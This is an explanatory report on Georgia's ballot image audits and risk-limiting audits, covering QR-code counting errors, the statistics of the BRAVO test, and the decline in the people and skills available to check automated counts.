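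The 159 do not include 102 ballots with at least one choice that nobody could read from the image. The audit treated those choices as blank and listed the ballots separately. Most came from Muscogee, Cherokee and Henry counties, where poor images made 86 printed ballots partly unreadable. Georgia Secretary of State's *Ballot Image Audit Proves Georgia Elections are Most Accurate in Nation* (2026) announced that 99.9924% of ballots had no discrepancies. That figure includes the 102 ballots, although the audit could not confirm every vote on them. In the same announcement, Secretary of State Brad Raffensperger said the audit proved the counts accurate "beyond a shadow of a doubt".

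In May, the software sent 4.4 times as large a share of the images to human reviewers as it had in November 2024. Wilson and colleagues attribute this mainly to the length of the ballots, because the software sends a whole ballot for review if it can't read even one contest. If the software fails on each contest independently with a small probability p, it flags a ballot with n contests with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly np. Length alone would explain the rise only if May's ballots had more than four times as many contests as November's, which seems unlikely.

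Wilson and colleagues name two other causes. The parties had added questions whose titles differed only in the last character, such as "Republican Party Question 1". The answers were all "Yes", "No" or blank, so they didn't show which question the software was reading. The ballots also had a third column, where faint printing made some choices unreadable.

### How "Yes" became "No" in Candler County

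In Candler County, the official count recorded some votes for a local sales tax as votes against it. Officials had disqualified a candidate for the county's Board of Elections. One scanner's list of choices no longer included him, but a touchscreen still had the old list.

The QR code identifies a choice by its position in the list and not by name. A simplified version with five choices shows how this went wrong:

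| Position | Touchscreen's list | Scanner's list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remaining candidate | Remaining candidate |
| 2 | Disqualified candidate | Write-in |
| 3 | Write-in | Yes to the tax |
| 4 | Yes to the tax | No to the tax |
| 5 | No to the tax | (nothing) |

A voter who chose "Yes" got a sheet printed with "Yes" and a code for position 4. The scanner looked up position 4 in its own list and recorded "No". It also recorded votes for the disqualified candidate as write-ins.

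The problem affected 12 ballots, all from the same scanner. Gordon County had one similar ballot. The audit's own tally of the printed text confirmed the winner of the tax vote. Wilson and colleagues say the result was safe because the margin was greater than 12, but it would have to be greater than 24 to guarantee that, since each flipped vote changes the margin by two.

The Georgia Secretary of State's press release *Raffensperger Announces Results of Ballot Image Audit* (2024) had declared the QR codes 100% accurate in November 2024. In Candler, a code could correctly record the voter's choice and still produce a wrong vote, because its meaning depended on the scanner's list. A voter could not have spotted the problem by scanning the code with a phone.

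The software caught the problem because it read the words on the ballots. A hand count of the tax vote would have caught it too, but Georgia law then required hand audits of only the top race and one other contest, according to Verified Voting's *Georgia Audit Laws*. The image audit adds most in local contests like this one.

### Another ballot's votes in Fulton County

In Fulton County, one scanner at the county's central office gave three ballots the record of an earlier ballot, usually the one just before. Each time, it counted the earlier voter's choices twice and left out the later voter's. The number of ballots stayed correct, so comparing it with the number of voters would not have revealed the problem.

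Enhanced Voting's staff decoded the QR codes on these three ballots by hand and found that they matched the printed text. This ruled out the touchscreens as the source of the error and suggested that the scanner was at fault, although Wilson and colleagues do not say what caused it. The error may have occurred more than three times, because copying the record from one ballot to another with the same votes would leave no discrepancy.

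Enhanced Voting reports that it has never found a QR code that disagreed with the text in nearly 10 million printed ballots. However, it very rarely decodes the QR codes. For almost all ballots, it relies on the text matching the scanner's record, which is good evidence that the code was right too.

### Four elections compared

The audits of four large elections give this record:

| Election | Contests | Images | Sent to people | Discrepancies on printed ballots | Discrepancies on hand-marked ballots | Unreadable images |
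|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 1,955 | 5,297,264 | 0.26% | 1 | 86 | 4 |
| November 2025 | 1,032 | 1,581,539 | 0.09% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| May 2026 | 1,785 | 2,081,900 | 1.14% | 16 | 143 | 102 |
| June 2026 | 91 | 1,111,856 | 0.10% | 0 | 23 | 0 |

The audit confirmed the winner of every contest in all four elections. It found no differences in two smaller elections that summer, with 21,222 ballots in July and 18,380 in August, according to the Georgia Secretary of State's *RLA, Ballot Image Audits of Special Election Confirm Election Outcome* and *Audits Confirm 100% Accuracy in Special Election Runoff Outcome*. The August audit appears to be the latest image audit the state has published. For the November 2026 midterms, Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026) gives figures only for the hand-counted audit.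 Tagami's *It's official* (2026) reports that Raffensperger has since certified the results.

The table understates how useful the audits were, because it leaves out some mistakes that counties corrected. In November 2024, Barrow County reported results from test ballots instead of real votes for two batches. Wilkinson County scanned its absentee ballots with an out-of-date ballot definition, which produced wrong results for the referendums on the back. Wilson and colleagues report that the audit exposed both errors and that the counties updated their official results before the state certified them.

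Raffensperger has used the figures to argue for keeping the touchscreens. In June, his office applied May's discrepancy rate for hand-marked ballots to a presidential election with more than five million voters and predicted almost 17,000 discrepancies. But nearly half of May's 143 discrepancies were the export mismatches, which were not errors in the count. The state's audit of the November 2024 presidential election found 86 discrepancies on 271,399 hand-marked ballots, a rate that would produce about 1,600 on five million ballots.

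The Georgia Secretary of State's office repeated the argument in July in *New Georgia Audit Reveals Every Ballot Error Came from Hand-Marked Ballots* (2026), where Raffensperger said that "human beings make human errors". But on seven of June's 23 discrepant ballots, all in McDuffie County, voters had marked their choice clearly and the scanner recorded no vote, possibly because of a printing fault. Peach Pundit, a Georgia political blog, objected that the announcement left out the touchscreen ballots with errors, which the same report included in the May results.

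A more serious flaw is that the comparison cannot detect when a touchscreen prints the wrong name, because the text, the code and the record still match. An unclear pen mark, by contrast, stays on the paper, where a reviewer can see it and disagree with the scanner.

### What the second count depends on

Andrew Appel, a computer scientist at Princeton University, set out the main objections in CITP's *Ballot tabulation by uploading scanned images for OCR is quite insecure*, a post on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He follows the ballot through the same steps and finds a weakness at each:

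- A hacked touchscreen can print anything, and few voters check the sheet carefully.
- A hacked scanner can save an invented image instead of a true one.
- The computers that store the images in county offices are poorly protected, so an intruder could replace some ballots' images with copies of others.
- It is unclear what protects the images while counties upload them.
- Anyone at Enhanced Voting could change the images or the totals.

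How serious these weaknesses are depends on what the state uses the software for. As long as the scanners produce the official result, changing only the images creates a disagreement that the audit should flag. To hide a false result, an attacker has to change the images and the records in the same way. That is harder for someone at Enhanced Voting, who does not control the official count, than for someone who has broken into a scanner or county computer that handles both the images and the records.

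| Fault | Would the image audit notice? | Would a hand count of the paper notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Touchscreen prints the wrong name and a matching code | No | No |
| Code disagrees with the printed text | Yes | Yes |
| Scanner records wrong votes but saves a true image | Yes | Yes |
| Scanner records wrong votes and saves a matching false image | No | Yes |
| Intruder changes images and records together | No | Yes |
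| Enhanced Voting hides a discrepancy | No, unless outsiders check the images | Yes |

Researchers showed in 2019 that software can alter ballot images automatically, so the risk of matching false images is not just theoretical. Matt Bernhard, who co-wrote that research, is now Enhanced Voting's director of security and auditing.

In June 2026, staff in Murray County rescanned a paper ballot, and its new image accidentally overwrote the image of a different ballot. The audit caught the error only because the county had exported its cast vote records a day earlier, before the overwriting. If the county had exported both the records and the images afterwards, they might have matched despite the error, and one voter's ballot could have disappeared from the audit undetected.

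Ballots can also be missing from both the images and the results. After the November 2026 midterms, officials in Seminole County compared the check-in list with the reported results and found about 388 more voters than ballots. According to *Georgia election upended by memory stick votes faces imminent deadline* (Trapnell, 2026), counting the missing votes turned a state representative's 58-vote deficit into a 262-vote lead. The state said that nobody had uploaded the results from one memory card. The county's elections supervisor disputed this and said the county's computer had not finished processing the last precinct. Scanners store images on the same media as results, so an image audit would probably have missed the ballots too.

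Appel argues that such basic reconciliation, not text recognition, also caught the errors that the 2024 audit is credited with finding. He is right that text recognition did not catch the error in Wilkinson County, where voters had marked the affected ballots by hand. But comparing ballot counts would not have caught it either, because the county had scanned the right number of ballots and misread their backs. Enhanced Voting found the error by comparing images with records.

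Enhanced Voting describes the audit's limits much as Appel does. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that the audit assumes counties supply genuine files in good faith, and that the voting system cannot sign its images to show they are unaltered. They also say an image audit does not replace checks against the paper. In November 2025, the text on one ballot in Hall County did not match the scanner's record. Wilson and colleagues report that the only way to confirm the ballot's contents was to check the paper. The county rescanned the batch and certified its results again.

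Even so, they doubt that a hand count would have been precise enough to settle a one-vote difference. Hand counts are good for showing that the right candidate won but poor for finding the one ballot in a million that went wrong, while the reverse is true of image audits.

### "Verification" or "tabulation"?

The objections are stronger if the software's count becomes the official one, which Georgia came close to trying in 2026. A 2024 law banned the state from counting votes by QR code after 1 July 2026 and made the printed text the official vote, but the state had no scanners that could count the text.

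Raffensperger's office proposed to keep the touchscreens and scanners and count the ballots twice. WSB Radio's *Georgia Secretary of State says ballot audit confirms accuracy of November elections* explains that the first count would use the QR codes to give a fast result on election night, and the second would read the text. At a legislative hearing in January 2026, a senator asked whether the software was for "tabulation" or "verification". Raffensperger answered that it was for verification, but the written material for the meeting had called it tabulation, as did a line in the state budget two months later.

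Whether the software "verified" or "tabulated" votes mattered legally, according to CITP's post, in which Appel notes that he is not a lawyer. If it only verified them, the official count would still come from the QR codes, which the law was about to ban. If it tabulated them, it would need federal certification, which it didn't have.

As an audit, the software can make a mistake without changing the result. If it produced the official count, it would need its own independent check, and the QR codes would be a poor one because they come from the same touchscreens and scanners. Appel instead proposes that most voters mark ballots with a pen, the existing polling-place scanners count them, and people inspect a sample of the paper. Raffensperger told the same hearing that counting everything by hand was impractical with 16 to 20 races on a ballot, and Appel agrees.

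Lawmakers put off the choice in a special session in June by moving the ban to 1 January 2028. ABC News' *Georgia's QR codes for counting votes will remain for midterms* (2026) quotes a Republican representative warning that without a new law, officials might have to count all the midterm votes by hand. Lawmakers also added hand recounts for a few very close statewide races.

### Who runs the check, and who disputes it

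Enhanced Voting ran all four large audits. It writes the software, investigates the discrepancies and reports on how well the audit worked. Its customer is the office that runs the elections, so both the company and the office have a reason to want good news. In practice, the company's reports describe failures in far more detail than the state's announcements do, and outsiders know about the failures in Candler and Fulton counties because of those reports.

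Outsiders can also see where the two counts differ, because the Georgia Secretary of State's *Contest Results Comparison* (2026) lists the original count and the audit count for each candidate. In the Democratic primary for labor commissioner, for example, more than a million people voted, and the two counts differed by no more than two votes for any of the five candidates. But checking that the audit count is right requires reading the ballot images independently.

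In October 2025, a new owner bought Dominion, which supplies Georgia's voting system, and renamed it Liberty Vote. Trump's supporters had falsely accused Dominion of rigging the 2020 election. The audit reports show little change in the equipment, with those from November 2025 and July 2026 both describing the Democracy Suite system with the same models of touchscreen and scanner. Some voters may trust the new owner more and others less. Checking results against the paper ballots makes the owner's politics less important, but the image audit still relies on the company's scanners.

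The political argument over QR codes only loosely follows the technical one. Trump, who claimed without evidence that Georgia's machines deleted or switched votes in 2020, wants hand-marked ballots. Appel wants them too, because the machines are vulnerable, but he has not claimed that anyone rigged a Georgia election. Carolyn Hugley, the Democratic leader in the state House, called the QR code a "manufactured issue", according to WABE's *Fight over Georgia voting system escalates ahead of November elections*. Raffensperger, a Republican, used the June audit to defend the touchscreens one last time while other leading Republicans pushed to replace them, AJC (2026) reported.

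The State Election Board funded the first image audit in 2024. Its executive director, James Mills, wrote to the US attorney general and other federal officials less than two weeks before early voting began in October 2026. Groves reports that Mills asked them to require security measures before the midterms and to give Georgia six months to stop counting QR codes. Mills also asked for investigations into the alleged alteration, destruction or withholding of election records, but gave no specifics. The board's only Democrat called the letter a bad-faith attempt to prepare a challenge to results Republicans might not like. A spokesman for Raffensperger accused the board of trying to cause chaos.

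By then, six image audits had confirmed every winner, but the argument continued. This was partly because an audit can show that the codes were right in past elections, but not that voters could have checked them. Sceptics who distrust the scanners also have no reason to trust the images they produce, although there is no sign that anyone has tampered with the machines during an election.

The paper records can settle that sceptic's doubts only if people trust whoever keeps them. In January 2026, the Trump administration seized large numbers of Fulton County's election records for an investigation into alleged irregularities, according to *How Brad Raffensperger is still defying Trump in 2026* (Groves, 2026). Anyone who uses those records to check a result must now trust that federal investigators, as well as the county, handled them properly.

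Publishing more records would help outsiders check the count, but it can also expose how people voted. Springer reports in *An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot* that public records from the May 2026 primary could link some voters to their ballots, and security experts told Groves much the same. The software flaw does not affect the results, and a corrected version has been certified since March 2023. Springer wants officials to install it before the next election.

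Georgia had not done so by the midterms. Instead, state officials said they were working with vendors to scramble records before release, and told counties to redact some information and refuse some requests. These steps may protect voters but could leave outsiders with less to compare against Enhanced Voting's results. The software update would address the secrecy problem without withholding records, and Raffensperger's office says it has asked the legislature to pay for upgrades.

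## Checking the count by hand

Someone who distrusts the scanners' images can still check the count by reading the paper ballots. Georgia did this for the 2020 presidential race, when workers in all 159 counties sorted and counted just over five million ballots in 41,881 batches. The Georgia Secretary of State's *Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2020) calls it the largest hand count in American history. It took from 11 to 19 November and covered only that race. A risk-limiting audit avoids most of that work by having people read a random sample, and becomes a full count only if the sample leaves too much doubt about who won.

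### From sealed boxes to a stopping rule

The audit follows these steps:

1. Election workers seal the ballots in containers with numbered seals, and compare the number of ballots with the number of people who voted.
2. Each county lists its batches and how many ballots each one holds. This list is the ballot manifest.
3. Officials commit to the machine's results, then generate a random number in public.
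4. Software uses that number to pick ballots or batches from the manifests.
5. People find the selected paper and read the votes by hand.
6. If the sample is strong enough evidence that the reported winner won, the audit stops. If not, officials draw more ballots, and they count everything by hand if the evidence never becomes strong enough.

The first two steps matter as much as the statistics, because a sample can include only ballots listed in the manifest. No random sample would have found Seminole County's missing votes if the manifest had left them out too. Georgia's rules require a log of the seal numbers before and after the audit, according to Verified Voting, which promotes paper ballots and audits.

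The third step's place in the sequence also matters, because someone who knew in advance which batches the state would check could alter only the others. WSB-TV reported that on 12 November 2026, randomly chosen state employees rolled 20 ten-sided dice to produce the number for the midterm audits.

### What a 5% risk limit means

The risk limit is the largest chance that, if the reported winner is wrong, the audit will stop early and leave that result in place. The reported winner is wrong if someone else would win a full and accurate hand count of the paper. With a limit of 5%, the audit then has at least a 95% chance of going on to a full hand count that corrects the result, whatever caused the error. The limit concerns only who won, so small mistakes in the totals can remain.

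Press reports often misstate what an audit's risk limit means. WSB-TV reported that Georgia's 2024 audit had a "95% risk limit", which would allow the audit to miss 19 out of 20 wrong outcomes. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution said the same audit verified the outcome with at least 95% statistical confidence. Many readers will take that to mean there is a 95% chance that the reported winner won, which the audit doesn't measure.

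The chance that the winner is wrong after a successful audit depends on how likely an error was beforehand. If that earlier probability was q and the risk limit is α, the probability afterwards is at most

qα / (qα + 1 − q).

An audit with a 5% risk limit reduces the chance of a wrong winner to 0.05% or less for someone who initially put it at 1%, but could leave it as high as 31% for someone who put it at 90%. So two people can accept the same audit as honest and reasonably end up with very different beliefs, although a lower risk limit or a full count would bring them closer together.

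The guarantee also depends on the full hand count replacing a wrong result. Verified Voting notes that Georgia law does not specify whether audit results are binding, and that the 2020 hand count did not replace the original figures. Both counts had the same winner, so nobody had to settle the question. If a future hand count showed a different winner, the original result might still stand, leaving the error uncorrected.

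### The BRAVO test

Philip Stark, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, invented risk-limiting audits. *BRAVO* (Lindeman, Stark and Yates, 2012) gives a simple rule for deciding when to stop such an audit. BRAVO is a ballot-polling method, so people look at individual ballots drawn at random and need only the reported result from the voting system.

Take a race between two candidates in which the reported winner has a share s of the votes. The audit tries to rule out the possibility that this candidate's true share is one half or less. Start with a score T = 1, and update it after each ballot:

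- If the ballot is for the reported winner, multiply T by 2s.
- If it is for the other candidate, multiply T by 2(1 − s).
- Stop when T reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% risk limit.

Each multiplier is the probability of drawing such a ballot if the reported shares are right, divided by its probability if the race was a tie. T therefore measures how many times more likely the sample is under the reported shares than under a tie.

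To see why the rule limits the risk to 5%, think of T as the money of a gambler who starts with $1. If the race was really a tie, the average multiplier is

½ × 2s + ½ × 2(1 − s) = 1,

so the game is fair. If the reported winner actually lost, the average is below 1 and the game is worse than fair. A gambler who plays such a game and quits on reaching $20 can't end up with more than $1 on average. But that average is at least $20 times the chance of reaching $20, so the chance can't be more than 1 in 20. Because the limit covers the chance of *ever* reaching $20, workers can check the score after each ballot without weakening the guarantee.

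Suppose the reported result is 55% to 45%. Each ballot for the winner multiplies T by 1.1, and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.9. If the first 600 ballots split 330 to 270, matching the reported result, T is 1.1³³⁰ × 0.9²⁷⁰, or about 20.2, and the audit can stop. If they split 315 to 285, T is still about 1. The reported winner leads in that sample too, but the sample is about as likely if the race was tied as if the reported result is right, so the audit has to continue.

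The average length of the audit follows from the logarithm of T. When the reported shares are right, each ballot adds an average of

D = s ln(2s) + (1 − s) ln(2(1 − s))

to ln T, which has to reach ln 20, or about 3.00. The last ballot usually carries it slightly past that point, by about ½ ln(2s). The average number of ballots is therefore about

(ln(1/α) + ½ ln(2s)) / D.

For a ten-point margin, D is 0.00501 and an audit needs 608 ballots on average. For a four-point margin, D is only 0.00080 and the average is 3,768. The number needed also varies widely by chance. At a ten-point margin, roughly half of audits finish within 460 ballots, but about one in ten needs more than 1,200.

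### Why a big state needs no bigger sample

At a 5% risk limit, the audit checks roughly 6/m² ballots on average, where m is the margin as a fraction of the votes, so halving the margin makes the audit about four times as long. The number of voters doesn't appear in the formula because a ballot drawn at random carries the same information about the candidates' shares whether it comes from a pile of 100,000 or five million, just as a cook can judge a large pot of well-stirred soup from the same spoonful as a small one.

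The size of the electorate begins to matter when the sample would be a large share of the ballots. In a town with 1,000 voters and a ten-point margin, drawing 600 ballots is not much easier than counting all of them. Auditing local races therefore takes a lot of work for the number of people they affect. Georgia's May 2026 primary had 1,785 contests, and most would have needed their own samples, which is a practical reason to use software for the contests that aren't checked by hand.

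A second kind of audit needs far fewer ballots. In a ballot-comparison audit, workers compare each sampled ballot with the scanner's record of that same ballot. If the margin is m and the reported winner did not win, the records must overstate the margin by at least m. One wrong record can overstate it by at most two votes, by turning a vote for the loser into a vote for the winner. At least m/2 of the records must therefore be wrong, and the chance that n random ballots all match their records is at most

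(1 − m/2)ⁿ.

The audit can stop once this falls to 5%. The table compares the two methods in a two-candidate race at that risk limit.

| Margin | Average ballots, BRAVO | Ballots, comparison with no mismatches |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 153 | 29 |
| 10 points | 608 | 59 |
| 4 points | 3,768 | 149 |
| 1 point | about 60,000 | 598 |
| 0.3 points | about 666,000 | 1,996 |

The bottom row has the margin from Georgia's 2020 presidential race. Finding about 666,000 individual ballots in boxes across 159 counties would have been a huge job, which helps explain why the state counted every ballot.

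Comparison audits can put ballot secrecy at risk. Workers must be able to match each record to its paper ballot, and anyone who noted the order in which people voted might then be able to work out their choices. For this reason, polling-place scanners are often designed not to keep a link between records and ballots.

*Dice, but Don't Slice* (Spertus, Glazer and Stark, 2025) improves ONEAudit, a method for cases where the records for a batch can't be matched to individual ballots. ONEAudit gives every ballot in the batch the batch's average vote and compares the sampled paper ballots with that average. Spertus and colleagues found that better statistical tests would cut the expected sample for San Francisco's 2024 mayoral race from about 200 ballot cards to about 100. Dividing the ballots into groups and sampling each separately increased the work.

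### A million ballots in November

Georgia's recent audits have sampled whole batches instead of single ballots. Workers can take one box, sort its ballots into piles and compare the piles with the machine's totals for it. This is simple but requires reading many more ballots. Suppose a race has 1,000 batches of 1,000 votes, each reported as 520 to 480. The overall margin is 40,000 votes. An error in one batch can overstate the margin by at most 1,040 votes, so at least 39 batches must be wrong if the winner is wrong. A random sample needs about 75 batches to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. That is about 75,000 ballots, compared with an average of 3,768 under BRAVO.

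A 2026 Georgia law expanded the audits to cover the races for US Senate, governor, lieutenant governor, secretary of state and attorney general, all 14 congressional seats, and one more state office. It also caps the risk limit at 6% for 2026 and 5% from 2028. Georgia had audited two contests in May, and WSB-TV's *Georgia’s secretary of state touts vote audits ahead of midterms* (2026) quotes the state's elections director as saying that no other state had ever audited more than two.

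VotingWorks, a non-profit that makes election software, ran the state's November audits with a 5% risk limit. Focal News reports that counters examined 600 batches containing 1,050,204 ballots, and that the audits confirmed the results. Counters checked 1,539,171 "vote opportunities" (one ballot checked for one contest), an average of about one and a half contests per ballot. The hand count matched the reported results for 99.98% of them.

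The remaining 0.02% comes to about 300 vote opportunities. Officials said this was well within the expected error of a hand count. That is plausible, since the Georgia Secretary of State's *2020 general election risk limiting audit* cites research that found error rates of up to 2% in some hand counts. But a low rate of differences doesn't show whether the people or the scanners were wrong. To find out, someone would have to recount the batches where the two counts differed.

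The match rate is also a poor summary of the evidence. An audit that matched on 99.98% of ballots could not confirm a race decided by 0.01% of the vote, while a much lower match rate might be enough in a landslide. The audits gave strong statistical evidence about the winners of 20 contests, which is narrower than Raffensperger's claim that they gave voters "hard, mathematical proof that their vote is secure".

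The new law also leaves officials less freedom to choose convenient races. In 2022, Raffensperger had the state audit his own re-election, which he won by 9.3 points, the widest margin in any statewide race that year. The AJC reported that he declined to audit the much closer Senate race, which was going to a runoff. The state did audit the runoff that December. The new law names 19 of the 20 contests to be audited, and a bipartisan group of state leaders votes on the other one.

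### When the paper may be wrong

Stark does not think an audit like this can confirm who won in Georgia, mainly because a hand count can't reveal that a touchscreen printed the wrong name. He set out his reasons in *Ballot-Marking Devices Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters* (2020), written with Appel and the computer scientist Richard DeMillo. In the BRAVO test, a "true" share means the share on the paper, so the 5% limit does not cover errors made before or during printing.

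In two studies, many voters barely looked at the printout they are usually expected to check. Appel, DeMillo and Stark cite an observational study of a Tennessee polling place in 2018, in which about half the voters did not look at their printed ballots. The others looked for about four seconds on average, although the ballots held eighteen or more choices. When University of Georgia researchers watched voters in the state in November 2020, fewer than half gave the printout more than a brief glance.

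Matt Bernhard and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested how many voters would notice an error on their printed ballots, which watching voters can't show. For *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (2020), they set up a realistic mock polling place with machines that changed one vote on every printout. Without prompting, 40% of participants reviewed their ballots and only 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong.

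To reverse a four-point margin among a million voters, a hacked program would need to switch slightly more than 20,000 votes. If 6.6% of the affected voters complained, poll workers would receive about 1,300 complaints, or one for every 760 voters. Some voters also make mistakes on the touchscreen and blame the machine, so poll workers at a busy polling place might not recognise one or two complaints as a warning.

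A voter who notices that the machine printed the wrong choice cannot prove what they touched on the screen. A poll worker can let that person vote again, but nobody can recover the intended votes of people who didn't notice. If officials concluded that the machines had changed enough votes to matter, they would probably have to rerun the election. By Rivest's definition, such a system is at best weakly software independent, because officials might detect the error but could not use the paper ballots to correct it.

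Raffensperger told WSB-TV in October that audits show that both the machines and the count are accurate. That is fair for the scanners but not for the touchscreens. His better argument, made in the Georgia Secretary of State's July announcement, is that voters make mistakes with pens too. Touchscreens prevent stray marks and votes for too many candidates, and they help people who cannot use a pen.

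Voters make slips with a pen one at a time, and the slips usually affect both candidates, while one altered program can move thousands of votes in the same direction. Touchscreens could therefore produce fewer errors in an ordinary election and still be more dangerous in an attacked one. Stark's objection is about attacked elections, and it doesn't depend on an attack having happened in Georgia.

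In the Michigan experiment, participants caught many more errors when poll workers told them to review the printout and when they carried a written list of their choices. The paper would be better evidence if voters brought their own lists, though the benefit depends on how many do. Under Appel's plan, most voters would mark their ballots with pens, so hacked screens could change far fewer votes.

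### What to leave to software

Software could speed up an audit by reading the ballots, which is the slowest part, but the audit can fail if that software shares a fault with the scanners. Suppose the paper ballots show 45% for the reported winner, but a fault makes the scanners report 55%. If the audit's software has the same fault, its sample will also show about 55%. T will reach 20 after about 600 ballots, and the audit will confirm the wrong winner almost every time. The stated risk limit would still be 5%, although the real risk would be close to 100%.

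Checking with different software from another company would be safer, but there is no good way to measure how much. The BRAVO calculation assumes that the votes are read correctly, and nobody can estimate the chance that someone has tampered with both programs. Human counters make more mistakes than good software, but observers can see the same ballot and object, and hundreds of counters are unlikely to make mistakes that all favour one candidate. Georgia's law allows only hand counting in these audits.

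Software is much safer for work that anyone can repeat. An outsider with the dice number, the manifests and the published method can draw the sample again and get the same batches. They can also add up the tallies and recalculate the risk. If VotingWorks's program had a fault in these steps, someone else's program would give a different answer from the same inputs.

The state also uses software to keep the audit open without biasing the hand count. If officials published the machine's total for each batch before the hand count, everyone could follow along, but the counters would have a number to aim for. The Georgia Secretary of State's *Audit Information* explains that in December 2022 the state published only a hash of the files containing the manifests and batch totals before the count. It released the files afterwards, so anyone could compute the hash and confirm that nobody had changed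 them in the meantime.

Georgia did the same in May 2026, when Raffensperger posted the hash on X on the day the count began. Counters then read 706 batches, and the results agreed with the machines to more than 99%, according to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026). The files cover every batch in the state, so an outsider can also check that the totals add up to the official result. The hand reading is the only step that nobody can repeat from a computer, so observers have to watch it in person. Georgia requires counties to hold the audits in public view.

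Software could also suggest extra ballots for people to inspect. The image audit already finds ballots where the printed text and the scanner's record disagree, and workers could pull the paper for each one. This would not weaken the risk limit as long as the random sample stayed separate and people still read all of it. Georgia's audit law does not provide for such targeted samples.

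## What happens to the people who could check

Georgia could count five million ballots by hand in 2020 because its counties had enough people who knew how to run a count. An organisation can lose that ability if its checkers leave, get out of practice, or stay skilled but accept the software's results without checking them. So far, checkers have left mostly because of money and politics. The evidence that software erodes their skill is mixed, but there is strong evidence that people defer to software.

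### Fewer fact-checkers

*2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide on 1 June 2026 for Duke University's Reporters' Lab. The number grew from about 180 at the end of 2016 to a peak of 464 in 2024. In 2025, ten projects opened and more than 30 stopped publishing. The Washington Post dropped its Fact Checker column, which had run for almost 20 years, after its author Glenn Kessler took a buyout.

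Many of the fact-checking organisations that survive have cut staff, which a count of projects doesn't show. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) reports survey responses from 141 organisations in 71 countries. In 2025, 38.3% of them cut full-time staff, up from 14.9% the year before. The share that checked claims about elections and politics fell from 95.6% to 87.6%, and coverage of every other topic fell too. These figures may understate the losses, because organisations that have closed don't answer surveys.

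Most of the damage came from funding cuts. In January 2025, Meta announced that its programme of paying outside fact-checkers to rate posts on its platforms would end in the United States. It continued in other countries, but its average share of the surveyed organisations' revenue fell from 45.5% to 34.3%. TikTok's share fell from 11.9% to 5.1%. The end of USAID, the American foreign aid agency, also reduced media funding in many countries. Logically Facts, based in Ireland, stopped publishing after it lost its income from Meta and TikTok.

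Automation played a small part in this. Meta replaced its American fact-checkers with its own version of Community Notes, in which volunteers do the research and software chooses what to display. There is little sign that readers have abandoned fact-checkers for chatbots, since 62% of the surveyed organisations said their audience grew in 2025.

### Turnover in election offices

American election offices are losing experience as well. WYSU's *Voting officials are leaving their jobs at the highest rate in decades* (2025) reports on research for the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank. About 41% of the local officials who ran the 2020 election had left before the 2024 one, up from a comparable rate of 28% in 2004. Close to 60% of the replacements had worked in elections before. But the share of chief officials with six or more years in the job is shrinking, according to News From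 The States.

Issue One's *New report reveals alarming election official turnover and offers solutions* covers eleven Western states, where half of the chief local election officials left between November 2020 and November 2025. About 76% of the departures were voluntary. Officials left in 80% of the counties where the 2020 presidential margin was five points or less, compared with 40% of counties where it was more than 50 points. That pattern suggests political pressure, although turnover was also higher in populous counties, which may explain part of the gap.

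In the Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey 2026* (2026), 32% of 834 officials said they had been threatened, harassed or abused because of their job. Only 16% used AI at work, most commonly to draft social media posts and create graphics, so AI is unlikely to have pushed many officials out of their jobs.

Federal support has shrunk at the same time. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) carried out more than 700 cybersecurity assessments and 1,300 physical security assessments for election offices in 2023 and 2024. Stateline's *Local election officials worry about federal cuts to security, survey shows* (2025) reports that the agency halted its election work in March 2025. *Written Statement of Lawrence D. Norden* (2026) says that the Trump administration dismissed the agency's election experts or put them on leave, and stopped funding a network through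 which officials in different states warned each other of threats. Norden, who works at the Brennan Center, adds that only 6% of officials think state and local governments have fully made up for the cuts. Some of the expertise has survived elsewhere. Former CISA staff helped start a group that advises election offices, and at least 13 states now pay for a similar warning service themselves.

These shortages could still speed up automation. An office that has lost its experienced staff has more reason to buy software and is less able to tell when the software is wrong.

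### Do people lose the skill?

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill after using AI comes from medicine. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish clinics. In late 2021, the clinics introduced AI that points out possible growths on the doctor's screen, and doctors then did some examinations with it and some without. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations before and 22.4% after.

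The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But patients in the two periods differed, and adjusting for the recorded differences may not have fully corrected for this. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the AI researcher Venet Osmani points out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the AI arrived, from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead.

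A Norwegian trial gives some support to that explanation. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after the clinics took it away.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 13, of whom 6 were experienced |
| Unaided examinations, before and after | 795 and 648 | 1,753 and 1,521 |
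| Timing of the "after" period | Doctors still used AI in other examinations | Doctors no longer used AI |
| What counted as a find | An adenoma or cancer | A polyp of at least 5 mm |
| Detection before | 28.4% | 29.7% |
| Detection after | 22.4% | 30.0% |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. Their result doesn't rule out a smaller lasting loss, because the 95% confidence interval for the experienced doctors runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

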